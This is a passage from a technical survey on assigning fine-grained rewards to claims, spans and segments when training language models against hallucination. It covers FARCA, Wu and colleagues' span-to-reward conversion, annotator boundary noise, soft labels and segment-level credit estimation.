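Gunjal and Durrett argue that atomic claims are often too small because they leave out what a reader needs to identify the subject. Wikipedia has pages on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer and a footballer, so a verifier may check a claim about one against the other's page. Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular" facts, which add only enough detail to identify the subject. If several versions do this, the best is the one that the most documents would support. "The Swedish footballer Ann Jansson" is better than a version with her date of birth, because many articles about her won't mention the date.

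They tested this on 726 claims about people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on evidence about the right person:

| Version of the claim | Average words | Accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Light rewording | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Free rewording | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

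All three kinds of rewording helped, which is good evidence for adding context. The evidence for molecular facts in particular is weaker, because free rewording was slightly more accurate overall. The molecular version did better on unsupported claims, but the accuracy figures suggest that only about 16% of the claims were unsupported, so its lead amounts to roughly six claims. With every version, the verifier got most of the unsupported claims wrong.

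Adding context to a claim can also lead a verifier to reject it when the original claim was supported. Suppose the claim "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The compilation album was released in 2018", and the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. The verifier will reject the claim although the date is right. Gunjal and Durrett created evidence with such gaps for claims from ChatGPT answers. Unnecessary context caused this kind of error in 1.7% of claims with light rewording and 9.6% with free rewording. They did not run this test on molecular facts.

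Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, aims to keep a claim's context without rejecting the whole claim when only part of that context is wrong. It represents a claim as a core statement with optional qualifiers. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the population is the core, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. The verifier checks the parts together but marks which ones are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the claim scores 2/3 instead of 0.

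Compared with scores based on human labels for 157 biographies, the resulting scores had an average error of 0.082 with the main model, against 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. Scoring the same extracted claims without partial credit raised the error to 0.092. This supports partial credit, but the human scores were also shares of atomic facts, which favours any system that counts small pieces.

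TriQua did less well at judging short claims as a whole. With evidence supplied, the same model achieved an F1 of 86.2% without splitting the claims and 85.9% with TriQua. The gap was wider for a smaller model, which scored 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with TriQua. TriQua rejected too many true claims because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. The test left out retrieval, where small claims might help to find better evidence. Still, splitting seems unnecessary with a strong verifier if one only needs a verdict on a short claim. It is more useful for finding which part is wrong.

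### From the claim back to the words

The verifier's rejection of "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon" is enough for evaluation but not for training, because a training algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and the answer doesn't contain that sentence.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses text matching to decide which token receives a claim's reward. The system extracts claims one sentence at a time, then finds the longest sequence of characters that the claim and its sentence share in the same order, allowing gaps. The reward goes to the token where the claim's last character falls. For the claim "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon", the match skips the sentence's words about 1889 and ends at "Lyon", so the penalty falls on the error.

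Rewording a claim can move the penalty to a different word, even if the claim means the same thing and the verdict is just as correct. Suppose the extraction model writes "Lyon is home to the Eiffel Tower", and for simplicity we match whole words and ignore capitals. The longest shared sequence is now "the Eiffel Tower", so the penalty falls on "Tower", and "Lyon" gets none of it directly.

In *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o instead writes out the facts in each sentence of a model's reasoning and copies the words that express each one. Rules then correct common errors. For example, if a name appears twice in a sentence, the rules match facts to its occurrences from left to right, and if rewording has replaced a pronoun, they trace the fact back to the pronoun. The system discards facts whose source it can't find. It matched about 98.3% of facts during training, but a match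 only means that the copied words occur in the text, and they could still be the wrong words for that fact.

FARCA also estimates how far to trust each verdict. The verifier gives a fact a score r from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported). The system then deletes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and has the verifier score the fact again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on that evidence. With Δ as the size of the change, the weight of the verdict is

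w = σ( (Δ − 0.16) / 0.2 ),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. In a check against human labels, three different verifiers were all more accurate when Δ was larger.

The weight determines how much a verdict changes the training signal. If A is the advantage of the whole answer, the advantage for the words that express the fact is

(1 − w)A + w r|A|.

Suppose the answer as a whole did well, so A = 1, but the verifier gives "stands in Lyon" a score of −0.9. If deleting the key evidence changes the score by 0.8, then w = 0.96 and the advantage is −0.83, so training makes "stands in Lyon" less likely even though it rewards the rest of the answer. If deleting the evidence doesn't change the score, then w = 0.31 and the advantage is +0.41. The verifier's score is less trustworthy in this case, so it reduces the reward for those words without reversing it.

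This is sensible protection against a bad verifier, but it weakens the penalty for invented details. If a model invents a detail that the evidence never mentions, deleting a sentence of the evidence will usually not change the score. The weight then stays at 0.31, and even the harshest verdict leaves an advantage of +0.38 in an otherwise successful answer. The formula therefore deals better with errors that the evidence contradicts than with pure inventions. True facts that appear in two sentences of the evidence have a similar problem, because deleting one sentence leaves the other, but this only weakens their reward.

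Xie and colleagues tested FARCA on two models with 3 billion parameters. These are the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over four tests of factual accuracy:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards for format and final answer | 23.2 |
| FARCA, with credit spread over each sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA, with every verdict fully trusted | 24.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

Tracing facts to particular words and weighting the verdicts each added only about one point. The comparison within FARCA is more informative than the comparison with ordinary rewards, because FARCA and the ordinary-reward system may differ in other ways. FARCA also raised the score on a set of maths problems from 53.2 to 63.2, and it's unclear why the score rose by so much, since the maths training used no factual credit. With credit spread over each sentence, the maths score was still 61.0.

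Even with a perfect extraction model, it would be somewhat ambiguous which words to penalize for a false claim. FARCA's instructions to GPT-4o include the sentence "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer." They give "Marie Curie was a famous chemist" as the source of the first fact, but just "physicist" and "writer" as the sources of the other two. The penalty would therefore cover one word if "writer" were false but six, including the name, if "chemist" were false, only because "chemist" comes first in the list.

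Alternatively, a system could assign shared words to every fact that uses them. When facts overlap, FARCA averages their advantages. Suppose "The Eiffel Tower" belonged to all four facts in the first sentence of the running example, with advantages of +1 for the three true facts and −1 for the false location. Those words would get +0.5. That seems reasonable, since the name is right, but the value depends on how many true facts the sentence contains.

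A more basic difficulty is that a false claim often links two things, and either could be the mistake. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon", the mistake is "Lyon" if the question was "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", but "The Eiffel Tower" if the question was "Which famous landmark is in Lyon?" The claim is judged false either way, and a system that extracts facts from a sentence without seeing the question can't identify which part is wrong. Here too, credit depends on the alternative one has in mind.

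*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) assigns credit without matching text. It runs the finished answer through the model twice, once with the information that the verifier used, such as a reference answer, and once without it. At each position it compares the model's two predictions for the next token and places most of the credit or blame where they differ most. Adding a note that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should make "Lyon" much less likely but barely change the probability of "1889". The wording of the claim no longer matters, and the question can help identify which word is wrong. But the method relies on the model to use the information correctly. If the note doesn't affect the model's predictions, "Lyon" and "1889" would get about the same share of the blame.

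## How do marked spans become rewards, and what errors does the conversion add?

A highlight on "Lyon" shows where an annotator saw a fault, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward at a particular token. The conversion adds two main kinds of error. Labeling a whole fixed segment as faulty also penalizes the correct words around a small fault, and the reward model trained on those segments makes its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues documented their conversion in unusual detail, so their system is useful for studying both kinds.

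### The conversion step by step

The researchers first trained T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 example answers. Annotators then highlighted faults in its answers to about 2,850 other questions, one answer per question. Of the highlights, 76% marked irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and the other 24% marked factual errors.

Under the any-overlap rule, the conversion labels a sub-sentence (for the first group of faults) or a sentence (for factual errors) "has error" if a highlight of the right kind covers even one word of it.

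The researchers made two exceptions. They ignored first-group highlights shorter than five words, because most of these carried little information or came from very strict annotators. For factual errors, they skipped sentences whose only errors belonged to the first group.

A separate classifier was trained on each set of labels. Both receive the question and the answer, with a marker before each segment of the answer, and predict at each marker whether the next segment contains a fault. The factual classifier also receives the Wikipedia passages.

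A third model scores the whole answer for completeness. Its training data came from corrected answers that the annotators wrote. The researchers matched each corrected answer to sentences in the passages, then did the same for four answers sampled from the language model. They treated a sampled answer as more complete if it covered more of the sentences matched to the corrected answer.

In the last stage, each classifier gives +1 to a segment without a predicted fault and −1 to a segment with one. The reward for token t is

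r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tₖⱼ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log( P(t) / P₀(t) ).

Here k is the kind of fault, j is the segment, and Tₖⱼ is the position of that segment's last token. The term 1(…) equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so a segment's reward arrives only at its end. Rₖ is the reward model's output and wₖ is its weight. The last term penalises the model for giving a token a much higher probability, P(t), than it did before this training, P₀(t).

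The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual errors and 0.3 for completeness. If both classifiers judge the Eiffel Tower answer correctly, and all of it is relevant to the question, the rewards are:

| Segment ending | Relevance | Factual errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower" | +0.3 | | +0.3 |
| "Gustave Eiffel's company" | +0.3 | | +0.3 |
| "330 metres tall" | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
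| "every seven years" | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8, plus completeness |

The first sentence earns +0.4 in total despite its false claim. This reward can still discourage the error, because PPO compares rewards with the value model's predictions, and the same sentence with "Paris" would earn +1.4. But the size of the penalty for the wrong city depends on the chosen weight.

### How well the reward models learned

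Wu and colleagues tested their reward models on answers kept out of training:

| Reward model | What it predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, repetition, incoherence | Whether a sub-sentence has a fault | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factual errors | Whether a sentence has a fault | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers is more complete | 70.9% | 50% |
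| Overall preference | Which of two answers people preferred | 57.2% | 50% |

The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label in the training data, or of guessing at random between two answers. The factual classifier's accuracy of 77.8% is only about 10 points higher than the roughly 68% that a classifier would score by passing every sentence.

The low score for overall preference doesn't establish the researchers' view that whole answers are harder to judge than specific faults, though that view may be true. Two of the models label segments, while the other two choose between answers. The completeness labels came from an automatic comparison with source sentences, which another model can probably imitate more easily than a person's overall preference. The answers in the preference pairs were sampled from a single model, so many pairs may have been nearly equal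 in quality. A lack of data doesn't seem to explain the low score, since the preference model trained on 14,981 pairs and the completeness model on 6,821.

The two classifiers are easier to compare with each other. The researchers also report an F1 of 67.5% for detecting factual errors. If errors were as common in the test data as in the training data (32% of sentences), the classifier's results for every 100 sentences were roughly:

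| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked an error | 23 | 9 |
| Annotator marked none | 13 | 55 |

More than a third of the sentences that this classifier penalises would therefore contain no marked factual error. Its kappa with the annotators is about 0.5, and the same calculation gives about 0.4 for the relevance classifier. Both are well below the estimated agreement between two people on the same segments, so the reward model seems to add more error than replacing one annotator with another would.

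The researchers looked at 20 sub-sentences that the relevance classifier had judged differently from the annotators, and all 20 contained background information whose relevance was debatable. The factual classifier often failed when a sentence heavily paraphrased the source. But it caught more than 80% of the false direct answers to the question, which made up over 80% of the marked factual errors.

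### What training achieved

Wu and colleagues ran two training experiments, both in 2023 and both on models with under a billion parameters. The first aimed to make GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. It used no highlights. Instead, an existing toxicity detector scored the text after each sentence, and the sentence's reward was the amount by which it had lowered the score:

reward for sentence j = toxicity before sentence j − toxicity after sentence j.

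If the score goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.6, then to 0.5, the three sentences get rewards of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second gets the largest penalty. The total is −0.5, the starting score minus the final one. The comparison system received a single reward of 1 minus the final score, which is 0.5 here. The two totals differ by the same constant for every answer, so this is a fairly clean test of whether delivering the same reward sentence by sentence helps.

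Sentence rewards reduced toxicity more than a single score did. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The text was also more predictable to a larger language model, which is a rough sign of fluency. However, the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and the same detector supplied both the rewards and the final scores. The researchers also tuned the two systems separately, so they differed in more than the timing of the reward.

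The second experiment used the question-answering rewards in the formula. Annotators compared answers to 200 test questions from a model trained with these fine-grained rewards and a model trained on overall preferences. They preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 61 cases (30.5%) and the other model's in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. The evidence for better completeness is stronger, with 39 wins and 19 losses for the fine-grained model. Annotators also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive material in its answers.

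However, relevance hardly improved over the starting model. According to the relevance classifier, 51.3% of sub-sentences were free of faults both before and after training with fine-grained rewards, while training on overall preferences lowered the share to 48.2%.

This comparison also can't isolate the effect of smaller units, because the fine-grained system had different labels and used a separate model for each kind of fault. The weights mattered too. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer length from 110 to 75 and lowered the share of sentences that the factual classifier accepted from 86% to 76%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to answer directly and relied less on the passages. Penalizing one kind of fault can therefore increase another, even if every highlight is correct.

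### One wrong word in a long sentence

The any-overlap rule labels a sentence "has error" if it contains a marked word. The first sentence of the Eiffel Tower answer does contain one, so the label is accurate. But training then penalizes all 18 words in the sentence, although 17 of them are fine.

PPO does not spread the penalty evenly over these words. A reward also affects the tokens before it, and with the setting that Wu and colleagues used for question answering, its effect shrinks by 5% for each token. Suppose that each word is one token, that there is no other discounting, and that the value model gives no useful information. The penalty then reaches these words in the following proportions:

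| Word | Tokens before the end of the sentence | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "330" | 2 | 90% |
| "Lyon" | 5 | 77% |
| "1889" | 12 | 54% |
| "The" | 17 | 42% |

The correct height gets more blame than the wrong city only because it comes later. A good value model would assign no blame to the words after "Lyon". Words before "Lyon" would still get some blame in a single update, but this should average out over many answers. In these experiments the value model was T5-base, smaller than the model it was helping to train.

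Shorter segments would reduce the problem but make the result depend on punctuation. If the system judged facts by sub-sentence, the penalty for "Lyon" would also apply to the other seven words in "stands in Lyon and is 330 metres tall". With a comma after "Lyon", the penalty would apply only to "stands in Lyon", and "and is 330 metres tall" would get a reward. If the model instead moved the comma from after "company" to after "Lyon", the sentence would be badly punctuated, and the penalty would apply to "completed in 1889 by Gustave Eiffel's company stands in Lyon", which includes the correct date but not the correct height.

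A highlight that crosses the boundary between two segments causes both to be labeled faulty. If an annotator starts one word early and marks "company, stands in Lyon", the penalty also covers all of "completed in 1889 by Gustave Eiffel's company", so it applies to 15 words instead of eight. With a weight of 0.5, the extra word changes the earlier segment's reward from +0.5 to −0.5.

### How boundary disagreement becomes label noise

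A simple model shows how often this should happen. Suppose that every segment has L words and that a fault of s words can start anywhere. On average the fault touches 1 + (s − 1)/L segments, which together contain L + s − 1 words. Subtracting the s faulty words leaves

sound words penalised = L − 1,

however long the fault is.

Now suppose that one annotator marks the fault exactly and another includes d extra words at the end. If d is no larger than L, the extra words reach a new segment with probability d/L. For a three-word fault and two extra words, this gives:

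| Words per segment | Sound words penalised, on average | Chance of reaching a new segment | Faulty labels in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 25% | 17% |
| 18 | 17 | 11% | 9% |

The last column shows the share of segments made faulty by the second annotator's mark that only that mark makes faulty. Longer segments make disputes rarer but larger, so they give a classifier more consistent labels without reducing the average amount of text in dispute. The probability of reaching a new segment is d/L, and each new segment adds L words, so the average is d words for any segment length.

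The noise is also asymmetric, because annotators who highlight generously increase the number of penalties more than strict ones reduce it. A highlight that is too long can cause an extra segment to be marked faulty, while one that is too short usually changes nothing as long as it still touches the right segment.

Real annotators probably cause fewer of these errors than the model predicts, because they tend to stop at punctuation, where the program also cuts. Similarly, *LEMON* (2026), which trains a detector of model misbehaviour on labels from an AI judge, reports that its judge mostly flagged whole clauses, so converting the flags to token labels did not spread false alarms beyond the flagged text. With sentence labels, a wrongly flagged clause would get the rest of its sentence labelled faulty too.

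In recent studies, annotators still disagree about which spans to mark. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), F1 between human annotators was at most 0.51 for overlapping error spans, and 0.43 by character on one widely used test set. In *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two people marked unsupported text in 100 long answers, and their kappa was 0.58 by character. After the researchers settled the disagreements, an automatic system matched the human labels with an F1 of 0.867 by sentence but only 0.569 by span.

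Part of the gap between sentences and spans comes from how common the faults were, so it is weaker evidence for using sentences than it looks. Raw agreement of about 80%, together with the kappa, implies that the annotators marked around 40% of the text, or possibly around 60%. A large majority of sentences may then have contained a mark. If the share was 70%, a system that flagged every sentence would get an F1 of 0.82. Sentence labels were easier to match, but 0.867 may not be much better than flagging every sentence.

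A reward model can skip the conversion and predict spans directly, but then it has to get the boundaries right itself. The reward model in *Text2Grad* (2025) marks good and poor passages in a model's answers. Of 1,150 good spans in the reference data, it matched 394 exactly and 468 partly. Of 812 poor spans, it matched 167 exactly and 274 partly and missed almost half, so finding the poor passages was a bigger problem than placing their boundaries.

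Rykov and colleagues try to make the boundaries less arbitrary with a system that builds up a statement in small steps and flags only the words that the failed step added. If a mushroom grows in China according to the source but in "northern China" according to the answer, the system checks "China", then "northern China", and flags only "northern". This works well for details that narrow down a true statement. It is less clear how to handle an error like "Lyon", where the whole location is wrong.

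### Errors that the labelling order hides

Wu and colleagues let annotators assign only one kind of fault to each span. If several applied, annotators were told to pick the first that fit from this list: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the source, unverifiable, incoherent.

The order saves time, because nobody has to check a fact that shouldn't be in the answer. However, it can combine badly with the two exceptions in the conversion. Suppose someone asks only how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and an annotator marks "stands in Lyon" as irrelevant:

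1. The order of faults means that the annotator doesn't also mark it as false.
2. The highlight has three words, so the researchers drop it from the relevance data, and the sub-sentence gets the label "no error".
3. The sentence has an irrelevant part but no marked factual error, so the factual classifier doesn't train on it.

An annotator can highlight a false statement without either classifier learning that anything is wrong. The relevance classifier even learns that the passage is acceptable. It's unclear how often this happened, but the two exceptions that cause it are each sensible on their own, so a team that tested them separately could easily overlook the problem.

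Leaving these sentences out of the factual classifier's training data is still better than labelling them correct, which would teach the classifier to accept unchecked claims. But the classifier later has to judge every sentence the model writes, including irrelevant ones, which are under-represented in that data. The final evaluation also left out text marked only as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent when calculating the rate of factual errors. If a model wrote more irrelevant text, that rate could therefore have missed more of its false claims.

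The researchers did not apply the five-word minimum to factual errors, where it would do much more harm. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a median length of five tokens for 13,277 unsupported spans in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, and 10.5% of the spans were a single token. A similar minimum would remove a large share of these errors, including one-word errors such as "Lyon".

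### Majority-overlap

An alternative to the any-overlap rule is to label a segment faulty only if highlights cover more than half of it. This majority-overlap rule would not label a segment faulty just because a highlight extends one word into it, but it would also miss most short faults. Just over half of the RAGTruth spans have five tokens or fewer, and none of these can cover more than half of a segment with ten or more tokens.

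Suppose three annotators mark "Lyon", "stands in Lyon" and "company, stands in Lyon". The rules give these labels for the two sub-sentences involved:

| Rule | "completed in 1889 by Gustave Eiffel's company" | "stands in Lyon and is 330 metres tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Any-overlap, with all highlights pooled | Faulty | Faulty |
| Any-overlap for each annotator, then a majority vote | Fine | Faulty |
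| Majority-overlap | Fine | Fine |
| Any-overlap for each annotator, then an average | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of words marked, averaged | 0.05 | 0.29 |

All three annotators found the wrong city, but the majority-overlap rule misses it. Scoring a sentence by the share of its words that are marked has the same weakness in a milder form. Brynjólfsson and colleagues give this kind of partial credit for redacted text, which makes sense when half of a phone number is still exposed. It doesn't suit factual errors, because one wrong word can make a whole sentence false.

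Current systems use both rules, though mostly on small units. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* labels a word as unsupported if a highlight covers more than half of its characters. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) labels a token as unsupported if a highlight touches it at all. Highlights seldom end in the middle of a word, so the choice of rule hardly matters for units this small. It matters a great deal for sentences, but there seems to be no published test of the two rules on the same sentence data. The lengths of the RAGTruth spans rule out majority-overlap for factual errors, but it might work for padding or irrelevance, which often fill most of a segment.

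### Averaging over annotators

Soft labels record the share of annotators who found fault with a segment. In the table, the date gets 0.33 and the city gets 1.00, which distinguishes a stray highlight from a fault that everyone saw. If a is the average label, a reward of 1 − 2a would give the date +0.33 and the city −1. Applying any-overlap to each annotator's highlights before averaging preserves the disagreement, while pooling the highlights first labels both segments as equally bad.

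Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested soft labels on 10,000 small images that many people had classified. The loss against the full range of human answers was 0.73 after training on the majority vote and 0.51 after training on soft labels, but accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%. If the same holds for text, soft labels would help more with a reward that reflects how likely a fault is than with one that is always +1 or −1.

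Soft labels are also less reliable with few annotators. When the researchers kept only five votes per image, training on one vote picked at random in each round gave a slightly lower loss (0.56) than training on the average of the five (0.59). Most feedback datasets have even fewer votes per item. Wu and colleagues had only one annotator for most answers, so they could not average votes for those answers.

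In a related study of text, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three annotators labelled the emotions in 1,677 sentences of a Hemingway novel. The researchers compared soft labels with a rule that accepted an emotion if any annotator had chosen it. They conclude that the "any" labels may give the best F1, while soft labels produce predictions that better reflect the annotators' disagreement. The better choice therefore depends partly on what the model should predict.

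The same study shows how blanks can distort an average. One annotator chose an emotion for only 184 sentences, apparently because she hadn't fully engaged with the task. Her average F1 with the other annotators was about 0.08 if her blanks counted as "no emotion", but between 0.38 and 0.40 on the sentences she had labelled. The researchers therefore treated her blanks as missing. Deciding how to treat blanks is harder when annotators highlight faults, because an annotator may leave a sentence unmarked either because they approved of it or because they overlooked a mistake.

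Overlooked mistakes are a serious problem for any method that averages and then applies a cutoff. If three annotators each notice a random half of the faults, at least one of them will find 87.5%, but a majority will find only 50%. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, may have run into this with AI annotators. Four models marked errors in maths solutions, any-overlap turned their marks into token labels, and the researchers averaged the results. They then compared the labels with those of two stronger models:

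| Models averaged | F1 with equal weights | F1 with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| Best three | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| Best two | 70.0 | 78.8 |

With equal weights, adding weaker annotators made the labels worse. These annotators almost never flagged tokens in correct solutions, so the low scores probably reflect missed errors more than false alarms. The learned weights had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same kind of reference labels used in the test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more annotators always give better soft labels.

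Two papers that label whole reasoning steps average different things, so their mixed results don't necessarily conflict. *AURORA* (2025) found that averaging several model judgements of a step was more accurate than taking a majority vote. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested soft labels, which are the share of eight attempts to finish the solution that reached the right answer. It found little difference between soft and yes-or-no labels on its original data, but yes-or-no labels were much better after it removed unreliable examples. A correct step can still lead to a failed attempt, so a soft label below 1 may reflect the difficulty of the remaining problem. Averaging seems most useful when it measures uncertainty about whether the step is wrong.

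Soft labels also help with testing a system. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) scored each translated word by how many of up to six professional translators had changed it. When they used only one translator's changes as the standard, the error detectors' scores overlapped so much that the choice of translator could change their ranking. Using several translators made the comparison much more stable. A team with a limited budget could therefore collect one set of highlights for most of its training data and several for the test set.

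### Leaving some words unjudged

The methods so far all give every word in a faulty segment the same label. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead allow for a highlight that is longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Their detector gives each token a probability of being false, and part of its training looks only at the highest probability in the span:

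span loss = −log( max p ) for a false span, and −log( 1 − max p ) for a correct one.

If an annotator marks "stands in Lyon", the detector can satisfy the span loss by giving "Lyon" a high error probability and the other two words low ones, but it has to learn from other examples that "Lyon" is the likely error. In a correct span, every token needs a low error probability. The researchers mostly use ordinary token labels early in training, because these give steadier guidance, and then gradually shift to the span loss. The same idea should work for sentences, since the any-overlap label also depends on whether at least one word is faulty. The paper's detectors did much better than measures of the model's uncertainty, although that comparison doesn't show how much the span loss contributed.

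Unmarked text may have no faults, or annotators may have missed them. Wu and colleagues give +1 to any segment that their classifier considers fault-free, but some of the segments it learns to treat as fault-free contain faults that annotators missed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on training coding agents, uses three labels instead. Training makes tokens that human feedback marks as positive more likely and those it marks as negative less likely. Neutral tokens provide no preference signal, but the model is still trained to predict them. If annotators often overlook faults, this seems safer than treating unmarked text as approved, though it gives up the evidence that most unmarked text is probably fine.

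CH-Wang and colleagues have the model rewrite the passages that annotators disliked and then learn from the original and rewritten versions, which avoids assigning numerical rewards to highlights.

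## Does a marked passage show what caused the fault?

The cause of a marked fault may be an earlier sentence that is itself correct. People use "credit" both for where a reader sees a fault and for which earlier choice made it likely. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes a similar split among process reward models. Some score whether each step is correct, while others estimate how likely the solution is to end in the right answer.

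Suppose someone asks how Parisians received the Eiffel Tower, and the answer scores 1 if everything in it is true and 0 otherwise. Let V be the expected final score at a given point, meaning the average score if the model finished the answer many times from there. The credit for a segment is then

credit = V(after the segment) − V(before the segment).

With some made-up values for V, a three-sentence answer might look like this:

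| Sentence | V before | V after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many artists hated the tower, as one of them made clear in a famous remark." | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| "Guy de Maupassant was among its best-known critics." | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| A remark that Maupassant never made | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

An annotator would mark only the fake remark, because the other two sentences are true. But the opening did twice as much damage, because once the model has introduced a famous remark, it has to produce one, and it usually gets quotations wrong.

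This is Zhang's definition of credit with the alternative specified, since V before the segment is an average over everything the model might have written instead. Credit therefore depends on the model. If the model could accurately reproduce the artists' remarks, the opening would do no harm, though the fake remark would still be false.

The two kinds of credit train the model differently. Penalizing the fake remark makes that remark less likely, but a model that has already introduced a quotation will probably invent another. The model becomes less likely to introduce the quotation if the penalty falls on the opening.

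Under this definition, a mistake can't lower V below 0, which limits how negative its credit can be. If the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly, even its most blatant mistake gets a credit no lower than −0.05. Once failure is certain, further mistakes get zero credit, although an annotator could mark all of them.

### The total stays the same

Write V₀ for the value before the first sentence and V₁, V₂ and V₃ for the values after each sentence. The credits add up to

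(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) = V₃ − V₀.

V₁ and V₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens with any number of segments, which is why this is called a telescoping sum. The total is always the final value minus the first, here 0 − 0.80 = −0.80, however one cuts the text:

| Segments | Credits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | −0.50, −0.05, −0.25 | −0.80 |
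| First two sentences merged | −0.55, −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Last two sentences merged | −0.50, −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Whole answer | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Merging segments preserves the total credit but no longer shows which step earned it. Credits can also cancel out. If one step raises V from 0.4 to 0.7 and the next lowers it back to 0.4, the merged segment gets zero credit, the same as if neither step had changed V.

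The last row is close to the advantage that whole-answer training gives every token, including those in the harmless sentence about Maupassant. Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward is also a difference between successive scores, but those scores are for the text so far, not the expected result. A fixed total also prevents a model from earning more reward by writing more steps.

### Estimating credit by sampling

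We can't observe V directly, but we can estimate it by having the model finish the answer several times from the same point and averaging the scores. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this at each segment boundary and subtracts neighbouring estimates to get each segment's credit.

Guo and colleagues sampled nine continuations per boundary in their experiments on short maths solutions, which gives a noisy estimate for any single answer. In the Maupassant example, the opening's credit of −0.50 would have a standard error of 0.20, small enough to show that something went wrong there. The next sentence's credit of −0.05 would have a standard error of 0.21, so even its sign would be little more reliable than chance. Guo and colleagues found that four or nine continuations were enough for training, presumably because the errors average out over many answers.

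They tried two ways of placing the boundaries. The simpler one cuts after a fixed number of tokens. The adaptive one counts the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, and in the main experiment starts a new segment after every five of them. The reasoning is that a token the model was almost certain to write can't change V much. If a token has probability p, then

V(before) = p × V(after) + (1 − p) × V(other tokens),

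so the token's credit is (1 − p) × (V(after) − V(other tokens)). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a token with a probability of 0.9 can't change V by more than 0.1.

These uncertain tokens often fall where the model makes a mistake. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, someone sells 24 maple trees and 600 pines. The model multiplies the price of a maple by 600, and the first digit of "600" is one of the uncertain tokens. An annotator would probably mark the same number, so in this case the mark would fall on the cause of the error.

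Guo and colleagues also tried applying credit only to the uncertain tokens in each segment. They compared their method with GRPO, a whole-answer method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. These are the accuracies of a model with 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

| Training method | All tokens | Uncertain tokens only |
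|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Credit by segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit helped in both cases, but its advantage shrank from 9.3 points to 3.1 when both methods trained only on uncertain tokens. Training only on those tokens therefore provides much of the improvement over ordinary GRPO without estimating credit.

Cutting after every two uncertain tokens was only slightly better than cutting after every five, while cutting after every 100 was much worse. These adaptive cuts also worked better than fixed-length segments and cuts at line breaks, despite using the fewest samples.

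Sampling separately at every boundary takes too much computation for long solutions, so Guo and colleagues sampled them as a tree. The model writes six opening segments of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 solutions per question. A segment's value is the average score of the solutions that branch from it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of the segments that branch from the same point. The sampled solutions also serve as training data, so less computation is wasted.

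They tested this on harder maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length:

| Maximum length in testing | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K tokens | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 84.0% | 84.8% |

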